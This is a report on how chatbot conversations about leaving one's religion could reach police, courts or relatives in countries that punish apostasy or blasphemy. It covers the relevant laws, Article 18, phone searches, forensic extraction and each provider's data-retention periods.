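# Surveillance and data-retention risks for people who discuss leaving their religion with AI chatbots

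## What do apostasy laws punish, and what does Article 18 protect?

Apostasy is the act of leaving a religion, whether for another or for none. About twenty countries restrict or punish it, most of them in the Middle East and North Africa, and nine of them allow the death penalty. A person there who begins to doubt may have nobody safe to ask, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can seem a private place to think aloud. But anyone holding the phone can usually read one copy of the conversation, and the provider, the company that runs the chatbot, usually has another. Police, a court or a relative could in principle get either copy. No publicly documented apostasy prosecution has relied on chatbot logs, so any estimate of the danger has to be based on the laws, company practice and cases involving other kinds of messages.

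Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations General Assembly in 1948, protects the freedom to change one's religion, which apostasy laws oppose. Governments made this promise to one another, and whether it also binds companies is a separate question.

### Apostasy and blasphemy

Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* (2022) defines apostasy as abandoning one's faith, and blasphemy as speech or action that shows contempt for God or for people and objects that believers hold sacred. A devout Muslim can therefore commit blasphemy, and a convert who quietly leaves Islam and never speaks ill of it commits only apostasy. Statutes do not always distinguish between the two.

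Brunei has one of the most direct apostasy laws. Section 112 of its Syariah Penal Code applies to a Muslim who declares himself a non-Muslim. The penalty is death if he confesses or if witnesses testify in the form Islamic law requires. On other evidence, the maximum is thirty years in prison, with whipping. The court must acquit anyone it believes has repented. A saved chatbot conversation would presumably count as other evidence, though police could also use one to press for a confession.

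Pakistan has no apostasy statute. Parliament did not pass a 2007 bill that would have punished men who left Islam with death and women with life imprisonment. Pakistan relies instead on blasphemy offences, which PJ Media's *Why USCIRF Says Pakistan Remains a Danger Zone for Religious Minorities* (2026) lists as sections 295-A, 295-B and 295-C of the penal code. Section 295-C makes insulting Muhammad a capital crime. It covers written words, insinuation and indirect insult, and does not require that the insult be public. Libya's penal code, by contrast, punishes a person who "publicly abuses" Islam. Someone in Pakistan who privately explains to a chatbot why he no longer accepts Muhammad as a prophet has arguably written something that could support a capital charge, even though the code does not make leaving Islam a crime. In 1990, however, courts there refused bail to a convert accused of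 blasphemy on the ground that conversion was itself an offence.

In Afghanistan, the Taliban have merged blasphemy and apostasy in written law. Their leader approved a new criminal regulation for the courts in January 2026, and the Afghan human rights group Rawadari obtained and published it. According to Amnesty International's *The Taliban Must Immediately Revoke the Criminal Procedure Regulation of the Courts* (2026), Article 16 treats a Muslim who insults a prophet as an apostate, punishable by death, or by six years in prison if they repent. Under Article 58, a woman who leaves Islam faces life imprisonment and ten lashes every three days to make her return. Article 26 sets two years in prison for leaving the Hanafi school, the tradition of Sunni law that the Taliban follow, so even moving to another Sunni school is a crime.

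The rules of proof in that regulation matter as much as the penalties. Rawadari's *Press Release Regarding the Implications of the "The Criminal Procedure Code* (2026) points out that the regulation makes confession and testimony the main ways of establishing guilt and grants no right to silence or to a lawyer. Another clause permits any Muslim who sees a sin committed to punish the sinner. A conversation found on a phone could therefore harm the user even if it were never presented in court. An interrogator could confront the user with it to get a confession, and a brother or neighbour could punish the user for it. It is unclear how far the Taliban apply the regulation. Amnesty International asked their authorities in February 2026 and had received no answer when it published its analysis.

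Muslim jurists disagree about whether leaving Islam should carry an earthly penalty. The classical schools mostly prescribed death for men, relying on sayings attributed to Muhammad. Many modern scholars argue that the Qur'an sets no earthly punishment and that those sayings concerned treason.

### Which states punish it, and why the counts differ

Humanists International's *The Freedom of Thought Report 2025* (2026) lists nine states where apostasy can be punished by death in all or part of the country. The legal basis varies widely among them.

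| State | Where the rule comes from | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Hanafi jurisprudence; Taliban regulation of 2026 | Death; for women, life imprisonment and lashes |
| Brunei | Syariah Penal Code, section 112 | Death or up to 30 years, depending on the evidence |
| Iran | No article in the penal code; judges apply sharia and clerical opinions | Death |
| Malaysia | Enactments of two states, Kelantan and Terengganu | Death on paper; federal law caps sharia courts at three years' prison |
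| Maldives | Penal code refers judges to sharia for offences with fixed penalties | Death |
| Mauritania | Criminal code, Article 306 | Death |
| Qatar | Law 11 of 2004, which adopts sharia penalties by reference | Death |
| Saudi Arabia | Uncodified sharia | Death |
| Yemen | Penal code of 1994 | Death, unless the accused returns to Islam |

Counting only written criminal codes would leave Iran and Saudi Arabia, two significant cases, off this list. A compendium of laws against conversion by the US Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF), a federal advisory body, and the Christian group ICC had a similar gap because it was limited to primary legal texts. Credible secondary reporting would have added thirteen more countries, including Afghanistan, according to Christianity Today (2023).

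State-level laws also make it harder to decide which countries belong on a list of those that punish apostasy with death. Humanists International's 2021 edition listed ten countries, including Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates but not Brunei, according to the National Secular Society's *Death sentence for apostasy in nearly a dozen countries, report says* (2021). Humanists International has since removed Nigeria and the Emirates and added Brunei. The Emirates' removal fits a reform described in The Tribune's *UNHRC urged to act against apostasy and blasphemy executions*, which reported that the advocacy group Jubilee Campaign told the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026 that the Emirates and Sudan had both abolished the death penalty for apostasy. Brunei's addition does not reflect a new law, since its code had been fully in force since 2019. Nigeria's removal is harder to explain, because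 twelve of its northern states still apply sharia penal codes and Malaysia remains on the list because of just two states.

Other counts are higher because they include blasphemy. Jubilee Campaign counts eleven countries, including Pakistan, where apostasy or blasphemy is punishable by death. *Killing in the Name of God*, a study of killings that states commit or tolerate on religious grounds, counts twelve across all offences against religion. Counting only blasphemy laws, USCIRF found the death penalty in five countries: Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

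The number of states that punish apostasy at all is less certain than the number that allow the death penalty for it. Pew Research Center counted 22 countries with apostasy laws in 2019, and 79 with blasphemy laws, out of 198 countries and territories. Its apostasy count included any penalty for leaving a faith and any restriction on conversion, enforced or not. *Killing in the Name of God* put the apostasy figure for the same year at 21. Pew's *Appendix D* (2026) reports that 45 countries limited conversion in 2023, up from 31 in 2007. This measure is broader because it includes limits imposed by any level of government, and Pew warns that changes in coding and in the available information can account for some movement between years. The two Pew counts therefore do not show that apostasy laws doubled between 2019 and 2023.

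### Law on paper and sentences in court

Courts rarely convict people for conversion alone. Two of the best-documented convictions, in Iran in the early 1990s and in Sudan in 2014, did not end in judicial execution. Qatar imposed no penalty for apostasy between its independence in 1971 and 2014, the latest year covered by an available check of its record. Brunei's ruler announced in 2019 that the country's moratorium on executions would also cover its new penal code.

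Apostasy convictions are limited partly because many of these laws let the accused escape punishment by returning to Islam, so a threatened person recants and the case ends. Prosecutors can also bring other charges. Egypt has no apostasy statute, but in 2007 a court there convicted a convert to Christianity under the law on insulting religion. In Mauritania, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, people have faced apostasy charges over articles or social media posts.

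Courts hand down sentences mainly under blasphemy laws. Pakistan has prosecuted more than a thousand people for blasphemy since 1988, and dozens are on death row, though Humanists International describes an effective moratorium on executions. In October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld one man's death sentence over material on a website and acquitted his brother, according to Leadership's *Pakistan Court Upholds Death Sentence For Christian Man Over Blasphemy*. Elsewhere, states executed people for blasphemy in 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary of Amnesty International's figures.

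Mauritania's Article 306 used to spare an accused person who showed remorse, but a 2018 amendment made death mandatory for blasphemy even if the accused shows remorse, according to ACN International, a Catholic charity. The country's latest review by other UN members included a recommendation to decriminalise apostasy, and Jubilee Campaign (2026) urged Mauritania to do so.

In most of these places, someone who confides in a chatbot therefore seems more likely to face a blasphemy charge than an apostasy charge, and the exact words they type may matter more than their disbelief itself.

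Apostasy can also have civil consequences. Jordan's penal code contains no apostasy offence, but Islamic courts hear apostasy cases, and any member of the community may bring one. A finding of apostasy can dissolve a marriage and cancel the right to inherit from Muslim relatives. Kuwait's family law attaches similar consequences to leaving Islam. A husband in a custody dispute or a cousin seeking an inheritance could therefore use a screenshot of a chatbot conversation to support an apostasy claim, even in countries that do not punish apostasy with death.

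### The text of Article 18 and of the Covenant

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects everyone's right to "freedom of thought, conscience and religion". This includes "freedom to change his religion or belief" and freedom to manifest it, alone or with others, in public or in private, "in teaching, practice, worship and observance". The clause about changing religion was contested from the start, and Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Declaration partly because of it.

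The Declaration is a resolution and creates no treaty duties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966 and which has been in force since 1976, does create them. Article 18 of the Covenant restates the freedom of thought, conscience and religion but replaces the Declaration's wording about freedom to "change" religion with freedom "to have or to adopt a religion or belief of his choice", a compromise made after several Muslim-majority states objected to the older wording. Its second paragraph adds a ban on "coercion which would impair" that freedom, which the Declaration lacks. The third paragraph lets states limit only the manifestation of religion, and the limits must be set by law and necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of other people. The fourth concerns parents' freedom to direct their children's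 religious education.

The freedom to adopt a religion includes the freedom to leave one, according to General Comment 22 (1993) of the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant. The Committee reads Article 18 as covering people who replace one religion with another or adopt atheistic views. As Humanists International stresses, the same comment protects "theistic, non-theistic and atheistic beliefs" and the right to profess none. It also says that states may not use or threaten physical force or criminal penalties to make people keep their faith or recant. If that is right, an apostasy law violates Article 18 even before any court applies it. The repentance clauses that make such laws look milder would be the clearest part of the violation, because they offer to spare a person's life on the condition that he professes belief.

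General comments carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty does, and several of the nine states have not fully accepted the treaty. Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Brunei have never joined the Covenant. Mauritania, Qatar and the Maldives joined with reservations or declarations that subject all or part of Covenant Article 18 to sharia or, for the Maldives, to its constitution. Afghanistan, Iran and Yemen accepted the article without conditions. Formal endorsement is a poor guide to practice anyway. Pew Research Center found that 147 of 198 constitutions or basic laws provided for freedom of religion or borrowed language from Article 18, while 126 contained provisions that substantially contradicted it.

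### Inner freedom of belief

Under the third paragraph of Article 18 of the Covenant, the state may, for good reason, limit outward religious acts such as worship and teaching, but it may not limit what a person thinks or believes. Lawyers call this inner freedom of belief the *forum internum*, and the state may not suspend it even in a public emergency.

General Comment 22 states that no one can be "compelled to reveal his thoughts or adherence to a religion or belief". The Committee based this rule on the ban on coercion, read together with Article 17 of the Covenant, which protects privacy and correspondence. An official breaks the rule if he asks a detainee whether she is still a Muslim and will not accept silence. On a natural reading, he also breaks it if he makes her unlock her phone so that he can look for the answer.

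A chatbot conversation belongs less obviously to the inner sphere. The user is trying out a thought with no human audience, much as in a diary, and nobody is teaching or worshipping. But a government could argue that the words became expression when they left the user's head and reached a company's computers, and Article 19 of the Covenant lets states restrict expression to protect public order or morals. Even if typed doubts count as expression, the state still may not use a restriction on speech to force someone to keep a religion.

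The word "compelled" leaves a more serious gap in the rule against compelled disclosure. When police obtain a log from the provider, they compel the company rather than the believer, who may never know. General Comment 22 dates from 1993 and does not address records of a person's thoughts held by someone else. Article 17, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, probably protects the believer better here than the rule against compelled disclosure does.

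### What the records contain

Laws and company policies commonly divide a provider's records into two kinds. Content data is what the user typed or uploaded and what the chatbot answered. Non-content data is information about the user and their sessions, such as name, email address, phone number, payment details, internet address, and session times. In many legal systems, a government needs a stronger order to obtain content, on the assumption that it is more intimate.

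That assumption holds only in part for a person leaving a religion. A transcript that shows disbelief but has no name attached may incriminate nobody until non-content data, such as a login record, identifies the user. The login record by itself proves only that someone used a very widely used product. The chatbot's answers could also be used as evidence, since a user may express a doubt indirectly for an hour and the reply may then restate it in one clear sentence that a prosecutor could quote.

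Such a record could reach police, a court or a relative in several ways. Someone could seize or borrow the phone and read the history there. The provider could still have logs after the user's copy is gone, and account details could link those logs to a named person. A government could request the records from the provider, directly or with another state's help. The provider could report the user to police without being asked. The conversation could also leak through a security breach, a shared link or an employee with access.

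## What happens when police or relatives get hold of the phone?

Anyone who holds an unlocked phone can read the chatbot conversations on it without involving the provider. Police have taken or searched phones in apostasy and blasphemy cases in Iran, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. In the best-documented cases, police first identified the suspect through a public post, a complaint, an informer's report or a raid on a gathering, then searched the phone for proof.

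### How suspects come to police attention

Iran has the most detailed record. Article18's *Scapegoats* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities arrested at least 254 Christians in 2025, up from 139 in 2024. Article18 is a Christian advocacy group that documents cases in Iran, and many of the people in its reports are converts from Islam. Its totals include people held for up to 24 hours, even those summoned for questioning and then released, according to *Forhold for kristne konvertitter* (2025), a study by Landinfo, the research centre of Norway's immigration authorities. One of the organisations that publish the figures with Article18 did not know of that definition.

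Iranian intelligence agencies try to place informants in the Christian gatherings that converts attend in neighbouring countries, and prosecutors have used attendance at courses in Türkiye as evidence. In late 2024 the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with its own intelligence service, began questioning Christians in at least five cities about money from abroad. Politics also affects the number of arrests. Article18 recorded 40 from the start of 2025 to the ceasefire with Israel on 24 June, and at least 54 in the month after it.

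Landinfo concludes that the Iranian state objects more to evangelising and organising house-churches than to private faith. If so, someone who has only typed doubts into a chatbot is unlikely to be a first target. The risk grows once police have another reason to take the phone, such as a single visit to a house-church or finding their number in another suspect's contacts.

On 8 May 2023 Iran hanged Yousef Mehrad and Sadrollah Fazeli-Zare for blasphemy over their online activity. They were the first people it had executed for blasphemy in nine years, according to Iran Human Rights' *Executions for Adultery and Blasphemy in 2023* (2024). USCIRF records that the authorities arrested Mehrad at his home in May 2020 after accusing him of belonging to a channel called "Critique of Superstition and Religion" on Telegram, a messaging app. The judiciary later accused the two men of running dozens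 of anti-religious platforms, but earlier reports mainly concerned that one channel, according to Iran International's *Two Iranians Hanged For 'Blasphemy' As Executions Continue* (2023). It is unclear how investigators connected Mehrad to the channel.

In Saudi Arabia, a complaint from a private citizen led to a death sentence for apostasy. Police in the city of Abha detained the Palestinian poet Ashraf Fayadh in 2013 after a man accused him of insulting God and spreading atheism. Fayadh said the accusation followed a quarrel in a café. Prosecutors added charges, unrelated to his beliefs, over photographs of women on his phone. A court sentenced him to death in November 2015, and in February 2016 judges replaced the sentence with eight years in prison and 800 lashes.

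Malaysian police arrested a 47-year-old man on suspicion of insulting Muhammad in a viral Facebook post, two days after someone reported it. They also seized the phone they believed he had used to upload the post, according to Bernama's *Man Detained Over Facebook Post Insulting Prophet Muhammad* (2026). The account was named "Sakti Sakti Sakti", so the phone was probably most useful for linking him to the post. Police were investigating him for causing religious disharmony, incitement and misuse of a network, not for apostasy.

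### What investigators have taken from phones

Esmaeil Maghrebinezhad, an electronics engineer from Shiraz who became a Christian in the early 1980s, described a phone search in his witness statement for Article18, *Esmaeil Maghrebinezhad*. Intelligence agents arrested him in January 2019 and only then searched his flat, where they took his phone, laptop, desktop computer, journal and late wife's diary. They accused him of apostasy, propaganda against the state, membership of a hostile group and insulting Islam. Article18's advocacy director said in Article18's *Esmaeil Maghrebinezhad* that the agents had no evidence against him before the arrest and went through his belongings to find some.

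Interrogators found a woman's name in Maghrebinezhad's contacts and demanded to know where she and her husband were. The couple had converted and fled the country, and Maghrebinezhad came to suspect that the husband had been a Revolutionary Guards intelligence agent. At Maghrebinezhad's trial, the judge produced a printout of Bible verses that a Christian television channel had sent to Maghrebinezhad's phone through Telegram. He agreed that he had received them, and the judge treated this as a confession. Another court sentenced him to three years for insulting Islam because he had answered a joke about seminary students with a smiling emoji.

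The prosecutor's office dropped the apostasy charge, even though Maghrebinezhad had refused to write that he accepted Muhammad as a prophet. An appeal court overturned his conviction for the emoji but upheld more than two years in prison on the remaining charges, and he left Iran.

His lawyer had argued that receiving a message without forwarding it proved nothing about membership of a group, but the court rejected that argument. This matters for chatbot users because much of any conversation is text they received. If a chatbot quotes the Gospels or sets out the case against a doctrine, similar material ends up on the phone, along with the question proving that the user asked for it.

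Prosecutors have also used phones as evidence of what someone believes. Twelve converts went on trial in the northern Iranian city of Nowshahr in November 2024, after the prosecutor wrote that they had identified themselves as Christians and that this was "supported by the messages exchanged in their phones", according to Article18's *Convert detained as 12 face trial after ‘identifying themselves as Christians’*. The case had begun almost a year earlier with raids on homes in the early hours after Christmas, according to Article18's *Christian converts incommunicado month after re-arrest*.

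Images can serve the same purpose. Agents arrested the convert Laleh Saati at her father's home in February 2024, after she had sought asylum in Malaysia and returned to Iran. They showed her photographs and videos of her baptism and other Christian activities in Malaysia during about three weeks of interrogation, according to Article18's *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025). A court then sentenced her to two years in prison. It is unclear whether the images came from her own devices, social media or an informer.

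The phone's role in the Mehrad case is less clear. *Sadrullah Fazeli Zare, the Man Executed in Iran for Criticizing "Superstitions"* (Dehkordi, 2023) reports that the judiciary cited a video on Mehrad's phone that allegedly showed a Quran burning, and said that his arrest had led investigators to Fazeli-Zare. According to DW's *Iran executes 2 over blasphemy charges* (2023), the judiciary also said that one of the men had confessed in March 2021 to publishing the material. The men's families and rights activists say that interrogators forced the confessions. Iran Human Rights at first listed an apostasy charge only against Fazeli-Zare, but its later annual report listed one against both men.

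Police may keep a phone long after they have the evidence they need for the original case. In April 2025 a court in Tabriz sentenced two converts to twelve years each for possessing multiple copies of the Bible. Both had already fled the country. The only evidence against them was the Christian literature in their homes, yet the judge ordered their phones and other electronic devices sent to the intelligence ministry for "research", according to Article18. The ministry could use the contacts and messages on those phones to find other people.

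Iranian interrogators could find answers to questions they already ask in a person's chatbot history. In 2024, hackers leaked files from the Tehran judiciary, including a February 2023 warrant for a convert's arrest. According to Article18, the warrant ordered officials to establish what religion the convert had followed, how they had come to evangelical Christianity, how they had drawn in others and where they had met. Someone who has discussed their doubts with a chatbot over several months may already have left a dated record that answers the first two questions. Iran's constitution forbids investigating people's beliefs, but the warrant shows that officials do it anyway.

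A chat history could also undermine a recantation, which is how many accused people escape punishment. Another leaked file records a ten-year sentence for a convert. The judge wrote that the man's statement in court revealed "the depth of his deviation" and made repentance unachievable. A judge who reasons this way could treat old conversations as proof that a defendant's return to Islam is insincere.

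### Whether any known case used chatbot logs

No apostasy prosecution based on chatbot logs is publicly known, and none of the religious cases described here involved a chatbot. This is only weak evidence that no such prosecution has happened. The leaked Tehran files run from 2008 to 2023, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so few of them could involve a chatbot. Article18 had not known about 58 percent of the cases against Christians in those files, and Maghrebinezhad could not even get a copy of his own verdict. A chatbot case recorded only by a local court, in Persian or Urdu for example, could easily go unnoticed abroad.

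An ordinary criminal case in the United States shows that police can obtain chatbot conversations by searching a phone. Police in Missouri arrested Ryan Schaefer, a 19-year-old student, over damage to 17 vehicles, and he reportedly let them search his phone. Without needing help from OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, they found a conversation in which he told the chatbot that he had been smashing windscreens and asked whether he would go to jail. Prosecutors described the exchange in court documents when they charged him, according to The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT* (2025).

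As in the Iranian cases, the police already had Schaefer in custody when they found the chat, and it gave them his own account of events and of his state of mind. A person questioning Islam might also ask a chatbot what will happen to them legally if anyone finds out. A hostile court could treat that question as an admission that the user knew they had committed an offence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that US law does not give ChatGPT conversations the legal privilege that protects what people tell a doctor, lawyer or therapist. Such privilege would be little help in Iran, where agents told Maghrebinezhad they had a search warrant but refused to show it to him.

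### What an unlocked phone shows

The simplest search requires no special equipment. Chatbot apps normally keep the user signed in, so an officer who opens one sees a list of past conversations. The apps usually title each conversation by subject, and a title such as "Doubts about the Quran" may be enough to start an interrogation. The officer can then open the conversation and photograph it, or search the history for a word such as "baptism".

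The list often includes conversations that began on a laptop or an earlier phone, which the current phone downloads when the app keeps its history in the user's account. A person may therefore carry years of conversations through an airport on a week-old phone. The history may also include uploaded photographs and documents, and transcripts of spoken conversations.

Some chatbots also save short notes, called memories, about a user to tailor later answers. A note might record that the user is an ex-Muslim or is hiding a conversion from their parents. Whoever has the phone can read these notes in the settings, or ask the chatbot what it knows about the user's religion and get a summary in seconds. An officer could take hours to find the same information in a conventional message history.

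Notifications can reveal what someone discusses with a chatbot even while the phone is locked. The app may send one when it finishes a long task or for a scheduled reminder, and the lock-screen preview may include the subject. The email inbox is more useful to an investigator. It may contain subscription receipts, which show that the person uses the service, and it receives the sign-in codes that some providers send. Someone who controls the inbox for a few minutes may be able to sign in to the chatbot on a second device and keep reading the conversations after returning the phone. They may also be able to request a downloadable export of the full account.

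Chatbots are also gaining access to other apps. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search the owner's text messages (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*). The owner has to install it and grant several permissions, and OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them. But if the plugin is active, anyone who takes the unlocked computer could ask ChatGPT to find every message about church. The people who wrote those messages never agreed to this, so a convert who has avoided chatbots could still be exposed through a friend's computer.

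### Forensic copies and deleted chats

Police can also connect a phone to forensic equipment and copy its contents. Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, which makes Graykey, sell this equipment to police. A basic extraction collects much the same data as an ordinary backup. A full extraction copies the phone's file system, including the databases where apps keep text, settings and sign-in credentials. Investigators can then search the copy by keyword and keep it after the owner gets the phone back.

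How much police or relatives can get from a locked phone depends on the model, the software and whether the owner has unlocked it since it last restarted. Until that first unlock, most of the data stays encrypted and the keys are unavailable. Afterwards, the phone keeps many of the keys in memory even when the screen is locked, so forensic tools have a better chance of extracting data. Switching a phone off before a checkpoint therefore gives some protection, but only if officers cannot force the owner to unlock it or give up the passcode, for example by threatening them.

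Some forensic products also use the credentials on a phone to download data from the owner's online accounts. If a chatbot app stays signed in, this could in principle retrieve the whole chat history, including conversations that were never on the phone. Police could then get the copies on the provider's servers without sending the provider a request.

Apps store conversations in different places. According to Sataua, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's desktop app stores them on the user's computer by default, but that users can choose cloud storage instead. The phone and web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have generally kept the main history in the user's account and temporary copies of some of it on the device. Programs that run a model on the user's own machine usually keep the whole history there.

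Local storage keeps a conversation from the provider but leaves the full text for anyone who takes the computer. That makes it a poor choice in a country where agents who raid a convert's home take laptops and hard drives along with the phone, as they did at Farrokh Kakaei's home in Karaj, Iran, in May 2024. The risk also depends on how the software stores conversations. In July 2024 the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito showed that ChatGPT's Mac app was saving them in unencrypted files that other programs could read, and OpenAI then released a version that encrypted them.

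Deleting a conversation removes it from the list in the app but may leave other traces on the user's devices and accounts. Which traces remain depends on the app and its version.

| Trace | What it can reveal | After the user deletes the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Short notes about the user, possibly including religion | May remain until the user deletes them separately |
| App database | Text of conversations stored on the device | Fragments may survive until the app overwrites them |
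| Notification records | A title or the opening words of an answer | May remain for some time |
| Email inbox | Sign-in codes, receipts, links to exported data | Remain |
| Backups | Whatever app data the backup included on that date | Remain until a newer backup replaces them |
| Screenshots and copied text | Any part of the conversation | Remain |
| Other signed-in devices | The same history | May remain on a device that has been offline |

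Deleting the app does not delete the conversations, which stay in the account and return when someone reinstalls the app and signs in. An empty history or a missing app may also make an interrogator suspicious. App stores normally list the apps a user has downloaded, so an officer can see that a chatbot was removed and ask why.

### Relatives

Relatives can often get into a phone more easily than police can. A husband may know his wife's passcode, and a brother may have set up the phone. A parent can press a sleeping teenager's finger to the sensor. Families also share tablets and computers, where a chatbot account may still be signed in. Relatives don't need a warrant or a forensic tool, and a glance at the list of chat titles may show them what the person has been discussing.

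Relatives who share a chatbot login can also read one another's conversations. Parental controls on a phone can show which apps a child has installed and how long the child spends in them. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, parents could link a teenager's account to theirs and change its settings, but they could not read the conversations that way. A parent who has the teenager's passcode can still read them by opening the app on the teenager's phone.

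Police also seize relatives' devices during raids. In February 2026 Iranian agents arrested Shakila Ghasemi, a member of the Baha'i religious minority, and took her parents' phones and laptops as well as her own. The same month, agents who arrested another Baha'i at his sister's home took her phone and her husband's, according to Human Rights Without Frontiers' *Religious persecution and issues* (2026). Bos's *Iran Christians Concerned About Jailed Convert* reports that agents who came for Rahmat Rostamipour, who led a house-church in northern Iran, took his two children's phones and tablets. A daughter who privately doubts Islam could therefore lose her phone, and the chats on it, because of an accusation against her father.

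There is less evidence about what families do with such discoveries than about what police do. Article18 reports that relatives target some converts in Iran but gives no figures. Families have reason to keep such matters quiet, and a beating at home produces no indictment that could be leaked. In January 2019 Rahaf Mohammed al-Qunun, an 18-year-old Saudi, barricaded herself in a Bangkok hotel room and said her family would kill her for leaving Islam. No court had charged her with apostasy. Her father denied abusing her, and Canada gave her asylum.

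Families can also exert severe pressure without violence. Maghrebinezhad recalls that his father-in-law objected so strongly to his conversion that his wife asked for a divorce. At the notary's office, a cleric asked her several times what was wrong with her husband. She said nothing, because an honest answer could have alerted the authorities to him. She later dropped the divorce and eventually became a Christian.

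Some of her relatives worked for the intelligence ministry. In a family like that, a cousin could send an investigator a photograph of a chatbot conversation within minutes. The user might never learn how the police found out, and the provider would have no record of a data request.

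## What does the provider store, and for how long?

The provider still has some copies of a conversation for a time after the user deletes it in the app. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (the maker of Grok) promise to erase an ordinary deleted chat within 30 days. Copies made for safety checks, training or feedback can last for years. A court can also suspend deletion, as one did for ordinary ChatGPT users in 2025.

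### The copies one message creates

When a user types, "Can I stop being a Muslim without my family finding out?", the app encrypts the message before sending it to the provider. The local internet company can normally see that the phone connected to a chatbot, but not what the user wrote. The provider's servers decrypt the message because the model needs readable text to answer it, so the provider has both the question and the reply.

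The provider saves conversations in the chat history in the user's account. A deleted conversation disappears from this history immediately, but the provider's own copy takes longer to erase. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company deletes it from its back-end storage within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same limit, except for chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons and chats it has already de-identified (stripped of identifying details) and separated from the account.

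ChatGPT may save uploaded files separately from the chat. If it does, a convert who uploads a baptism certificate for translation will not delete the certificate by deleting the chat. Some custom versions of ChatGPT also send data to outside services, which may keep it for longer than 30 days under their own policies, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

A provider may receive material that the user never meant to send. In one test, a programming tool from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the company, then promised to delete all user data uploaded up to that point.

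Providers also check conversations for misuse. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores from the automated check for up to seven. A question about leaving Islam should not trigger a flag by itself, but a frightened user might also ask how to get a false passport or paste in a relative's death threat, and an automated system could flag either.

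People also read some conversations. Reviewers, including contractors, see a subset of Gemini chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last updated June 2026). Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It disconnects them from the account before contractors see them but keeps related details such as language, device type and location, which may be enough to identify someone. xAI (2025) allows a limited number of staff to read conversations, and Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) describes review by people and automated tools.

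If a Claude user allows their chats to be used for training, Anthropic may keep another, de-identified copy for up to five years in the systems that prepare training data. Anthropic introduced this period in autumn 2025, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but cannot remove it from a model already trained. It is unclear whether deletion also erases a de-identified copy that has already entered the training systems. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, although a trained model cannot be searched like an archive of chats.

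Users may not realize that sending feedback can let a provider keep their chats for years. Anthropic keeps the data that goes with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. When a Gemini user who has turned off saved activity sends feedback, Google also collects that person's chats from the last 24 hours and may keep them for up to three years. Feedback about an unrelated chat could therefore give Google a conversation about leaving religion from earlier that day.

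Gemini's memory feature uses past chats to generate what Google calls "personalized insights", and it may draw on sensitive information in those chats. Google tells users who want to stop this to delete the relevant chat. ChatGPT users can turn memory off, but OpenAI says safety features may still use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT can therefore draw on more past information than the memories a user can see.

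Google says it also collects chat summaries and the model's "thinking steps", the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer. Like the chatbot's replies, either could make explicit a doubt that the user had only hinted at.

### Retention periods by provider

Retention practices are harder to establish for three of the six large providers than for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI's May 2026 privacy policy allows 30 days for deletion unless the company needs the data for legal, compliance or safety reasons, according to the copy in *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days* from ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms. xAI has since issued a version dated 11 October 2026, so the clause may have changed.

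Meta's general retention clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, sets no fixed period. Meta keeps information "as long as we need it" and decides case by case. According to ConductAtlas, Meta may also keep data longer to obey a court order, prevent harm or investigate violations of its rules.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, keeps what users type for as long as they have an account and stores it in China. In its privacy policy, the company also tells users not to enter sensitive information, such as religious beliefs, so anyone who follows that instruction cannot discuss their own loss of faith with the chatbot.

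| Provider | A chat the user keeps | A deleted or temporary chat | Copies that can last longer | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | As long as reasonably necessary; the user can delete it | Deleted: within 30 days. Incognito: 30 days | Training copy, 5 years; feedback, 5 years; flagged text, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years | Undated help page; latest privacy policy 8 July 2026 |
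| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it | Deleted: within 30 days. Temporary: up to 30 days | De-identified chats; security and legal holds; separately saved files | Undated help page |
| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Deleted: no number of days in the notice. Temporary: 72 hours | Chats seen by reviewers, 3 years; feedback, 3 years | 29 June 2026 |
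| Meta | Case by case | Users can delete chats; no fixed period | Court orders, harm prevention, investigations | Undated copy |
| xAI | As long as the user wishes | Deleted or Private Chat: within 30 days | De-identified chats; safety, security and legal reasons | 12 May 2025; policy of 5 May 2026 similar |
| DeepSeek | As long as the account exists | Users can delete history; no period given | Rule violations; legal claims; business interests | 10 February 2026 |

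Google is the only provider in the table that automatically deletes chats the user hasn't deleted, and its 18-month limit is still a long time for someone hiding a conversion. ChatGPT and Grok chats stay until the user deletes them. After a user deletes a chat, Google can keep a copy for up to three years if the chat was reviewed, while other providers promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days.

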